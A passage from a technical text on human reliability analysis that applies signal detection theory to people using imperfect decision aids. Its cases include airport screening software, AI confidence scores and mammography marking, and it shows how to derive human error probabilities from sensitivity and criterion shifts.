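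But the three-level alert in that experiment gave pilots little more information than the binary one. Its middle level appeared for 10 conflicts and 11 harmless aircraft, so it left pilots almost as uncertain as before. When Wickens and Colcombe divided these cases equally between "yes" and "no", the alert's d' was 1.15, compared with 1.33 for the binary version. A related dissertation by Colcombe reports four experiments in which likelihood alerts did not offset the harm that lowering the alert threshold did to other tasks.

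Even when the extra levels contain useful information, people may not use it because they do not understand the scale. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that a higher number meant stronger evidence, but not how much stronger. For an aid with a d' of 3, a value of 0.50 means the odds that the aid is right are about 4.5 to 1, and a value of 2.14 means odds of about 600 to 1. Few people could work this out from the display. The 2019 result suggests that changing the format is not enough to solve the problem.

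Using every level also takes effort, because the person has to adjust the criterion more finely from case to case. People adjust too little even with a binary aid, but this alone would not remove the benefit of extra levels. In the running example, a screener who always made half the optimal shift would reach a team sensitivity of 2.96 with four levels, compared with 2.71 with the binary aid. The gain disappears if the screener treats red like amber and yellow like green, using the same two criteria as with the binary aid. An analyst who finds no benefit should therefore check whether people distinguished between the levels.

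### Confidence scores from AI

Many AI systems give a confidence score with each answer, which can serve as a likelihood alarm with a very fine scale. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) distinguish the calibration of these scores from their metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a calibrated AI is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. An AI that gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one is badly calibrated but has perfect metacognitive sensitivity, and a user who learned its scale would know when to overrule it. Developers can often correct calibration without changing the model, but they usually have to change it to improve metacognitive sensitivity.

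Li and Steyvers model this by scoring advice, so that the signal is a correct AI answer. Let d be the distance between the average confidence of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The ideal user switches to the AI's answer when its confidence makes it more likely to be right than the user's own. If the AI is right on a share a of cases, and the user is equally sure of every answer and right on a share h, then

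final accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / d − d/2

Here logit(p) is ln[p / (1 − p)]. The first term covers cases where the user keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases where they rightly adopt the AI's.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people who watched dots of four colours and chose the most common colour. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, had a chance to change their answer, and then learned the correct one. Each person worked with one of five AIs. In the table, metacognitive sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The last column comes from putting each group's unaided accuracy into the formula.

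| AI accuracy | Metacognitive sensitivity | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time, because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. The participants came within about four points of the formula's predictions. They could in principle have done even better, because people are surer of some of their own answers than others and can use that too.

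Li and Steyvers's participants used graded output much better than Bartlett and McCarley's did. A likely reason is that the AIs in Li and Steyvers's experiment were wrong on at least a third of trials, so participants had many chances to learn what low confidence meant, whereas the 93% aid made only about seven errors in 100 images. No experiment described here has tested this explanation directly. Feedback does not explain the difference, because both experiments gave it after every trial.

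Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that people can even perform worse with a graded alarm than with a binary one. Graduate students searched simulated subway baggage for weapons and blades with a binary alarm and with a four-level one ("Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" and "Safe"). The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with only six people at each accuracy level. Performance with the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. At 90%, participants' d' averaged about 2.8 with the binary alarm but only 1.87 with the four-level one, well below the system's own 2.56.

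Zhou concludes that designers should use graded alarms for less accurate systems and binary alarms for accurate ones. The evidence for this is limited, because each group had only six people and the graded alarm showed no significant advantage at lower accuracy. The size of the drop in d' is also hard to explain. With a neutral criterion, a fall from 2.8 to 1.87 means about 10 more errors in 100 images, but the 90% system gave an intermediate message for only 16 images in 100. Unless participants got most of those wrong, they must also have done worse on images with a clear "Danger" or "Safe" message.

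The wording may have contributed. "Danger" was a more reliable message in the four-level alarm than in the binary one, although Zhou describes it as meaning the same thing in both. Based on the planned message frequencies, a "Danger" message from the 90% system was right 79% of the time in the binary alarm and 89% in the four-level one. With the 70% system, the figures were 50% and 69%. Each participant used both alarms, so they had to learn two meanings for "Danger".

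### Omissions and commissions at each level

Omission errors are harder to count with a likelihood alarm, because it is unclear which signals the aid failed to report. In the running example, the yellow level means a 23% chance of a weapon. If 23% of yellow bags hold one, the aid has described the risk correctly, even for the bags with weapons.

An analyst who calculates a single omission rate can get very different values from the same behaviour. The table shows this for the ideal user of the four-level aid.

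| What counts as an aid failure | Weapons affected, of 1,000 | Missed by the ideal user | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | 11 | 9 | 84% |
| Green or yellow | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Anything below red | 389 | 56 | 14% |

The same problem affects commission errors. The analyst should therefore report each level's miss rate, false-alarm rate and likelihood ratio. If a single rate is unavoidable, they should say which levels count as failures and use the same definition when comparing aids.

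Separate rates for each level also show how people use the scale. The analyst can plot ln(beta) at each level against the log of that level's likelihood ratio. An ideal user's points lie on a line with a slope of −1, because stronger evidence from the aid calls for a more liberal criterion. A slope of −0.5 means the person shifts their criterion half as far as they should, a criterion-shift ratio of 0.50. If two neighbouring levels have the same ln(beta), the person probably treats them as one.

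The most serious failures become very rare, which makes them hard to study. To observe 50 weapons at the green level, an analyst would need about 4,400 weapons, compared with 500 to observe 50 that the binary aid had missed. A hierarchical probit regression can reduce the problem by treating the criterion as a smooth function of the likelihood ratio, so that data from all levels help to estimate it. But this method assumes people respond to the levels in proportion, and the students who answered 12 of 18 amber warnings but only 1 of 34 yellow ones may not have done so. The analyst should compare the fitted line with the raw rates at each level before relying on it for the rarest cases.

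## Turning sensitivity and criterion into human error probabilities

An analyst who knows a person's d' and criteria can calculate human error probabilities (HEPs) from the formulas for the hit and false-alarm rates:

P(miss after silence) = Φ(c − d'/2), with c and d' taken after silence

P(false alarm after an alarm) = Φ(−d'/2 − c), with c and d' taken after an alarm

When the aid is wrong, the miss rate is the HEP for omission errors and the false-alarm rate is the HEP for commission errors. For the screener with a d' of 2 and criteria of −0.55 and +0.55, both HEPs equal Φ(−0.45), or 0.33.

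No published method of human reliability analysis seems to take d' and c as inputs. The conversion is therefore a derivation from signal detection theory, and nobody has validated it as a way of producing human error probabilities. If the analyst applies it to the data that supplied d' and c, it only returns the observed miss rate, because c − d'/2 equals −z(H). It is useful for predicting the errors people will make with an aid that nobody has used yet, because the analyst can work out new criteria for that aid and recalculate.

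The words "omission" and "commission" have broader meanings in human reliability analysis. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, give the example of a reactor operator who skips an alarm check (omission) or checks the wrong alarm (commission). Neither error requires a mistake by an aid, so an analyst should check which errors a published omission rate includes before using it.

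### An event tree for the person and the aid

An event tree shows the possible events in order, with a probability on each branch. Here the tree splits first on whether the aid is right, then on whether the person is. The table shows the paths that end in an error for the 90% aid and the screener with criteria of ±0.55. The subscripts stand for "alarm" and "silence".

| Bag | Aid | Probability of that output | Formula for the person's error | Probability of error after that output | Product |
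|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Right (frame) | 0.90 | Φ(c_a − d'/2) | 0.061 | 0.0545 |
| Weapon | Wrong (no frame) | 0.10 | Φ(c_s − d'/2) | 0.326 | 0.0326 |
| No weapon | Right (no frame) | 0.90 | Φ(−d'/2 − c_s) | 0.061 | 0.0545 |
| No weapon | Wrong (frame) | 0.10 | Φ(−d'/2 − c_a) | 0.326 | 0.0326 |

The HEP for a miss, given that the aid has failed, is 0.33. The total HEP, 0.087, is the sum of the two products for weapons. Both are probabilities per weapon, so the analyst has to multiply by the share of bags with a weapon to get a rate per bag.

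The choice of HEP depends on the risk model. If the model already has an event for software failure, the conditional HEP applies to the screener's branch after that event. If the model treats the screener and the software as one barrier, the total HEP applies. An analyst who multiplied the software's failure probability of 0.10 by the total HEP would get 0.0087 as the probability that both miss a weapon, about a quarter of the correct value, 0.0326.

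Multiplying 0.10 by the unaided HEP of 0.159 is a more tempting mistake. The product, 0.016, would be the total if the screener and the software were independent barriers. The real total is more than five times as high because the screener misses more of the unframed weapons than before and also passes some of the framed ones.

### How the probabilities change with the aid's accuracy

Suppose that half the bags hold a weapon, both errors are equally bad, and the aid is right on a share R of weapons and of harmless bags. Let k be the criterion-shift ratio. The person's criteria are then ±k × ln[R/(1 − R)]/d', and

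HEP given aid failure = Φ(k × ln[R/(1 − R)]/d' − d'/2)

total HEP = R × Φ(−k × ln[R/(1 − R)]/d' − d'/2) + (1 − R) × (HEP given aid failure)

The table applies these formulas to three screeners with a d' of 2. The first shifts the criterion by the optimal amount (k = 1), the second shifts it by half that amount (k = 0.5), and the third uses criteria of ±0.55 with every aid.

| Aid accuracy | Optimal shift: given aid failure | Optimal shift: total | Half shift: given aid failure | Half shift: total | Always ±0.55: given aid failure | Always ±0.55: total |
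|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.154 | 0.18 | 0.155 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.112 | 0.26 | 0.123 | 0.33 | 0.114 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.070 | 0.33 | 0.087 | 0.33 | 0.087 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.059 | 0.33 | 0.074 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.56 | 0.021 | 0.33 | 0.063 |

The figures are for missed weapons, but false alarms have the same probabilities because the example is symmetrical. As the aid improves, the first two screeners miss fewer weapons overall but a larger share of those the aid fails to report.

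Many methods of human reliability analysis start from a basic HEP and multiply it by a factor for each adverse condition. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) criticise SPAR-H, an established method for nuclear plants, for relying on static multipliers or simplified formulas. A single multiplier for "works with automation" could not reproduce the values in the table, because the multiplier depends on the aid's accuracy and on whether the HEP is conditional on aid failure. With optimal use, the HEP given aid failure is 1.3 times the unaided 0.159 when the aid is 60% accurate, 3.4 times at 90% and 5.7 times at 99%. The multipliers for total misses at the same accuracies are 0.97, 0.44 and 0.06.

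A fixed HEP given aid failure would be correct for the third screener, who never adjusts. This case is realistic, because Carragher and Hancock's participants seem to have shifted their criteria by about the same amount with a 93% system as with a 98% one. But the total still changes with the aid's accuracy, and 0.33 would be wrong for anyone with a different d' or different criteria. Before using a fixed value, an analyst therefore needs evidence that people do not adjust.

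### Models of mammography readers

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) used a similar tree to model cancers missed when specialists read mammograms with software that marks suspicious features. They considered two ways of describing how the reader and the software work together.

In Strigini and colleagues' first model, the reader examines the films alone and then looks at the software's marks. A feature goes unexamined only if both the reader and the software miss it. The reader then has to classify the examined features correctly. Strigini and colleagues rejected this model as a general description because nobody can observe where noticing a feature ends and classifying it begins, and readers may not examine a marked feature in the same way as one they found themselves. The reader and the software may also tend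 to miss the same cancers.

Their second model makes no assumption about how the marks affect the reader. It needs only the reader's probability of failure when the software succeeds and when it fails:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | software succeeds) + P(software fails) × t

t = P(reader fails | software fails) − P(reader fails | software succeeds)

The quantity t measures how strongly the reader's success depends on the software's. We can calculate it from signal detection theory as Φ(c_s − d'/2) − Φ(c_a − d'/2). For the screener who makes half the optimal shift with the 90% aid, t is 0.27.

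If readers' reactions to the software stay the same, better software cannot reduce the miss rate below P(reader fails | software succeeds). This floor is 0.061 with that screener's criteria. Strigini and colleagues warn that t may change when the software does, for example if readers become less attentive. Under signal detection theory, the floor can change too, because a person who knows that the alarms have become more reliable should dismiss fewer of them. An ideal user's miss rate after an alarm falls from 0.018 with the 90% aid to 0.0005 with the 99% aid.

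Strigini and colleagues also show why an analyst should estimate the probabilities separately for different kinds of case. Their example uses invented but realistic figures for easy and difficult cancers:

| Cancers | Share in trial | Share in practice | Software fails | Reader fails if software fails | Reader fails if software succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
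| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Readers miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice, because practice has fewer difficult cases. The average HEP given software failure also falls, from 0.61 to 0.46, although readers and software perform the same on each kind of case in both settings. An analyst who applied the trial's 0.61 to practice would overstate the risk.

By the same figures, better software would help mainly with difficult cancers. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth would lower the overall miss rate in practice only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on easy cancers without a mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. However, a large t does not prove that the marks influence readers. It would also arise if a class mixed cases that are easy for both reader and software with cases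 that are hard for both.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, the group later developed a way to estimate such effects from data (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013). They reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support, using stepwise regression to estimate the software's effect on readers' decisions. They point out that common assessment methods can miss cases in which an aid makes decisions worse. Such a regression can supply HEPs for the cases studied, but without a criterion in the model it cannot predict how readers would adjust to different software.

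### Estimating the shift in criterion

To predict HEPs for a new aid, an analyst must predict the criteria people will use with it. An experiment at one accuracy is not enough, because the criterion-shift ratio can fall as the aid improves. The screener who makes half the optimal shift and the one who always uses criteria of ±0.55 behave identically when the aid is 90% accurate, but their total HEPs differ by a factor of three when it is 99% accurate. The analyst should therefore measure the criteria at three or more accuracies, including at least one close to that of the planned aid, and plot the observed difference in ln(beta) against the optimal difference.

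People may also respond differently to alarms and to silence. The analyst can then use a separate ratio for each, k_a and k_s, and start from the person's unaided criterion, c_0. With H and F as the aid's hit and false-alarm rates,

omission HEP = Φ(c_0 + k_s × ln[(1 − F)/(1 − H)]/d' − d'/2)

commission HEP = Φ(−c_0 + k_a × ln(H/F)/d' − d'/2)

This version also works when signals are rare or misses have serious consequences, because c_0 already reflects how the person responds to those conditions. It assumes that the aid leaves d' unchanged. If d' falls when people use the aid, the analyst should use the aided d' in the formulas and re-estimate the criteria with it.

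Schuler (2024) provides evidence for separate ratios in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation that includes a meta-analysis of how often people follow an aid without checking. Blind compliance with alarms rose with the share of alarms that were correct (a slope of 0.74), and blind reliance on silence rose with the share of silences that were correct (0.89). People checked more when the aid was worse, with slopes of −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silence, although the difference between the slopes was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

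These results also suggest that people defer to the aid's silence more often as the aid improves, so an analyst who assumed a constant rate of deference would underestimate omissions with a very accurate aid.

### Actual, stated and experienced accuracy

The aid's actual accuracy determines the first branch of the event tree, but people set their criteria according to the accuracy they believe it has. Suppose the supplier of the 90% aid tells screeners that it is right 99% of the time. A screener who believed this and shifted optimally would use criteria of ±2.30. They would miss 90% of the weapons the aid failed to report and 9.1% of all weapons, compared with 54% and 7.0% if they knew the aid's true accuracy. The same would happen if a 99% aid deteriorated to 90% and nobody noticed.

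Experience can also mislead screeners, because they rarely learn about the weapons they miss. With optimal criteria and the 90% aid, the aid will have framed 95% of the weapons the screener catches. Someone who judged the aid by those weapons alone would think it framed 95% of all weapons.

In Schuler's experiments, people searched images for threats while performing a tracking task. They used feedback after each trial to adjust separately to the aid's alarms and its silence, and their behaviour moved toward the theoretical optimum. Those who also received figures for the aid's accuracy adjusted slightly faster. People therefore seem to respond to both stated and experienced accuracy, but these experiments do not show how they would adjust without regular feedback.

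A screener may keep the old criteria for some time after a software update. If the software's accuracy improves from 90% to 99% and the criteria stay at ±0.55, the HEP given aid failure stays at 0.33 and the total HEP falls to 0.063. If the screener later shifts the criteria by half the new optimal amount, the HEP given aid failure rises to 0.56 and the total falls to 0.021. A test in the first week could therefore underestimate omissions when the software fails and overestimate misses overall.

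The lag may be long. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers are rare in screening and that the software seldom misses them, so readers may not see enough failures to notice an improvement. If 1% of bags hold a weapon, an aid that detects 90% of weapons misses one in about every 1,000 bags, and an aid that detects 99% misses one in about every 10,000. An analyst can calculate HEPs with the old criteria and again with the new ones, and use the two sets as scenarios for the months after an update.

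### Lapses and difficult cases

The formulas allow HEPs to become almost zero, which is unrealistic because attention sometimes lapses. If a person lapses on a share λ of cases and passes those bags by default, the probability of a miss becomes

λ + (1 − λ) × Φ(c − d'/2)

A lapse rate of 2% would hardly matter with a poor aid, but with the 99% aid it would nearly triple the ideal user's total HEP, from 0.010 to 0.029. Almost all the extra misses would be weapons that the software had framed. If the screener follows the software during a lapse instead, the total barely changes. The analyst therefore needs to know both how often people lapse and what they do by default when they lapse.

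The d' in the omission formula should come from cases that the aid gets wrong, because these cases may also be hard for people. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto reports on a Dutch study in which radiologists made more mistakes on the mammograms that the AI was less certain about. In the earlier correlated-evidence example, a screener who ignored the software missed 44% of the unreported weapons. A further shift of 0.55 in the criterion would raise this to about two-thirds, twice the 33% the analyst would get from the overall d' of 2.

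### Carrying uncertainty through to the probability

Estimates of d' and c are not independent, because both come from the same hit and false-alarm rates. The first screener's omission HEP is 0.33, based on 100 weapons the aid did not report and 900 harmless bags it cleared. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.42. Treating the errors in d' and c as independent would give 0.26 to 0.40, which is too narrow.

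A prediction for a new aid is less certain. Suppose d' is estimated from an unaided baseline of 1,000 weapons and 1,000 harmless bags, and the criterion-shift ratio is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. For the 90% aid, the predicted omission HEP would be 0.33, with an interval of about 0.25 to 0.42. For the 99% aid, it would be 0.56, with an interval of about 0.37 to 0.73. The same error in the ratio produces a wider interval for the better aid because the optimal shift is larger.

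The uncertainty in the ratio also matters because a higher ratio increases one HEP and reduces the other. With the 99% aid, raising the ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the HEP given aid failure from 0.38 to 0.73 but reduces the total HEP from 0.049 to 0.012. No single value of the ratio is therefore cautious for both, and using the upper limit of each would assume that the same person both overuses and underuses the aid.

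The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in the HEPs is by simulation. A Bayesian hierarchical model produces thousands of plausible combinations of d' and the criteria. The analyst calculates both HEPs for each combination, then reports the average and the range that contains 95% of the results. This preserves the correlations between the inputs.

Differences between people need the same treatment. If c − d'/2 has an average of m across screeners and varies normally with a standard deviation of s, the average HEP is

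Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

When errors are rare, the average HEP across screeners can be much higher than the HEP of the average screener. With the 99% aid and half the optimal shift, the average screener misses 1.6% of the framed weapons. If s is 0.5, the average across all screeners is 2.7%, because weaker screeners raise it by much more than stronger ones lower it. The average omission HEP would hardly change, since it is close to one half.

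Very small HEPs, such as the ideal user's 0.0005 probability of missing a framed weapon, also depend on the shape of the normal curve far from its centre, which researchers cannot check with experiments of ordinary size. For probabilities this small, an analyst should rely on evidence about lapses rather than on the formula.

### What the error databases contain

*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and continued reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to address these limits with IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of human error rates from plant operation, simulators, experiments and expert judgement. The NRC published the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in 2025, after a draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra,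 *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*.

The draft sorts error rates by 20 factors that influence performance, such as noise, fatigue and task complexity, but not by the accuracy of a decision aid. It puts evidence about misleading displays under the completeness and reliability of information, which it classes as complete and reliable, incomplete, or unreliable. Aids that are right 60% and 99% of the time could therefore both count as unreliable.

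One entry concerns pilots dealing with aircraft icing in a simulator. They failed to prevent the first signs of a stall in 7.9% of cases with an accurate status display, 20.6% without the display, and 73.6% with "(30%) inaccurate information". It is unclear from the entry whether 73.6% covers all cases with that display or only those in which it was wrong. If it covers all of them, pilots must have failed in at least 62% of the cases with correct information, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.9%.

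The figure is therefore more likely to be a conditional HEP. If pilots failed in 7.9% of cases when the display was right, the total would be 0.7 × 0.079 + 0.3 × 0.736, or 28%. That is still worse than having no status display, but far below 74%. An analyst would have to check the original experiment before using the entry. The entry also gives no false-alarm rate, so an analyst can't calculate d' and c from it.

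For another entry, six experts estimated how often control-room crews would fail to consult an alternative source when their main source of information was wrong. They put the HEP at 0.012 if the error was obvious and 0.32 if it was not. These values come from the draft's table, but the draft's text swaps them. The difference fits the omission formula, in which stronger contrary evidence makes people more likely to overrule an aid. If the criterion is the same in both cases, the two HEPs correspond to a difference of about 3.6 in d'.

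The draft also includes an experiment in which students chose between two options while the coherence of the information fell from 100% to 10%. Their error rate rose from almost 0 to 0.4 along a smooth S-shaped curve. This supports treating an HEP as a continuous function of conditions. But coherence describes the quality of the students' own evidence, so the curve resembles the effect of a lower d' more than the effect of a less accurate aid.

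Xing and colleagues warn that the error rates they list often reflect several conditions at once and cannot be used directly as HEPs. Their database is still useful for checking predictions and setting limits. One of its tables lists the lowest error rates people achieve under good conditions, which could help an analyst choose a minimum lapse rate.

The NRC has also asked Idaho National Laboratory to study automation in digital control rooms. Park and colleagues coded the level of automation in simulator tasks, meaning how much of a task a machine performs, and used rank correlation and logistic regression to test whether it was related to errors. To calculate the HEPs in the event tree, an analyst would also need to know how often the machine was right.

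### What the meta-analyses can supply

The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know how accurate its software for predicting aircraft conflicts had to be before it would help controllers. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies of people working with and without imperfect aids. They measured the benefit of each aid in standard deviations and fitted a straight line:

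benefit = 7.11 × aid accuracy − 4.64

The line reaches zero benefit at an accuracy of 65%, which suggests that aids less accurate than this do more harm than good. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%, and accuracy explains only 24% of the variation in benefit. Only two of the studies, both by the same research group, found that aids made performance worse, and without them there would be no crossover from benefit to harm. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between benefit and either the aid's hit rate or the share of its alarms that were correct.

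A crossover could arise because people give weak aids too much weight, and it need not occur at the same accuracy everywhere. A screener with a d' of 2 who always used criteria of ±0.55 would do worse with an aid than without it if the aid's accuracy were below 63%. The crossover would be at 59% with criteria of ±0.36 and at 73% with criteria of ±1.10. The 63% figure may be close to 65% by coincidence, since the 12 studies used different tasks and many measured speed or performance on a second task.

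A more basic limitation for risk analysts is that the regression predicts average performance, which resembles the total HEP more than the HEP given aid failure. An aid can greatly improve average performance even if people miss most of the signals it fails to report.

Rein and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the conflict software depended on which harmless situations they counted. Its accuracy was above the interval when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none. The event tree avoids part of this problem because misses depend on the aid's hit rate, not on the number of easy harmless cases. For false alarms, the analyst still has to decide which harmless cases a person would need to judge.

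### Rare events and trained crews

Human error probabilities estimated from volunteers who saw frequent signals may not apply to trained crews, who follow procedures, work in teams and deal with rare events.

Suppose that 1% of cases are signals, a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and the aid is right 99% of the time. A person with a d' of 2 who starts from the best unaided criterion, and shifts it half the optimal distance in response to the aid, would miss 42% of the signals the aid fails to report. If training raised d' to 4, they would miss 5%. Using the 42% figure for a well-trained crew would therefore overstate the risk about eightfold.

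The pattern is more likely to transfer. Without the aid, the person with a d' of 4 would miss only 1.5% of signals, but the aid's silence would make a miss nearly four times as likely even for them. Rare signals may strengthen this effect. When only 1% of cases contain a signal, the 90% aid is right in 99.9% of the cases in which it stays silent but in only 8% of those in which it gives an alarm. If professionals respond to these percentages as the people in Schuler's meta-analysis did, they will rely heavily on silence and comply less with alarms. An experiment in which half the cases contain a signal would then underestimate their omissions and overestimate their commissions.

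Some evidence suggests that trained people also make such errors. IDHEAS-DATA includes an exercise in which reactor crews had to start emergency cooling when two water-level readings fell below 12%. The gauges stuck at 16% and 14%, and seven of ten crews failed to start cooling when they should have (95% interval about 35% to 93%). The result shows that trained crews can have a high HEP when their instruments give misleading readings, although these crews were also busy with another problem and a gauge is not quite a decision aid.

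Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine after a false automated alert, although they had previously said they would not. According to Stein's review, experts are less prone to such errors than novices but still make them. In one experiment that Rein and colleagues analysed, certified air traffic controllers gained almost nothing from an aid that was right 67% of the time but clearly benefited from one that was right 75% of the time. The accuracy of an aid therefore matters to professionals too, although two comparisons cannot show how their criteria change.

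Having a team does not justify multiplying HEPs as if each member worked alone. If two screeners both see that the software is silent and each has an omission HEP of 0.33, the chance that both miss the weapon is 0.11, even if they judge the bag independently. Squaring the unaided HEP would give only 0.025. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, so even 0.11 may be too low.

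The best answer to the objection is to measure the inputs in the real workforce. Park and colleagues describe a programme that collects data from students on simplified simulators to complement, but not replace, data from licensed operators on full-scale ones. An analyst could similarly test volunteers at many levels of accuracy to find out how criteria change, and test a smaller number of professionals at one or two levels to estimate their d' and criteria.

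Stein recommends that organisations using AI in nuclear safety review monitor people's behaviour as well as the AI's accuracy. They would record how often reviewers accept, change or dispute the AI's output, and insert errors without warning to see how many the reviewers detect. These blind tests would measure the conditional HEP directly, although Stein does not offer a formula for HEPs. About 85 inserted failures would be enough to estimate an HEP of 0.33 to within 0.10. The results would also test any prediction based on d' and c.

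Inserted failures can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Adding 42 unreported weapons to every 1,000 real ones would make an aid that catches 99% of weapons appear to catch only 95%. If the extra false frames matched and screeners adjusted by half the optimal shift, their HEP given aid failure would fall from 0.56 to 0.40, so the test would understate the risk in normal work. Spreading the tests over a long period reduces this effect but delays the estimate.
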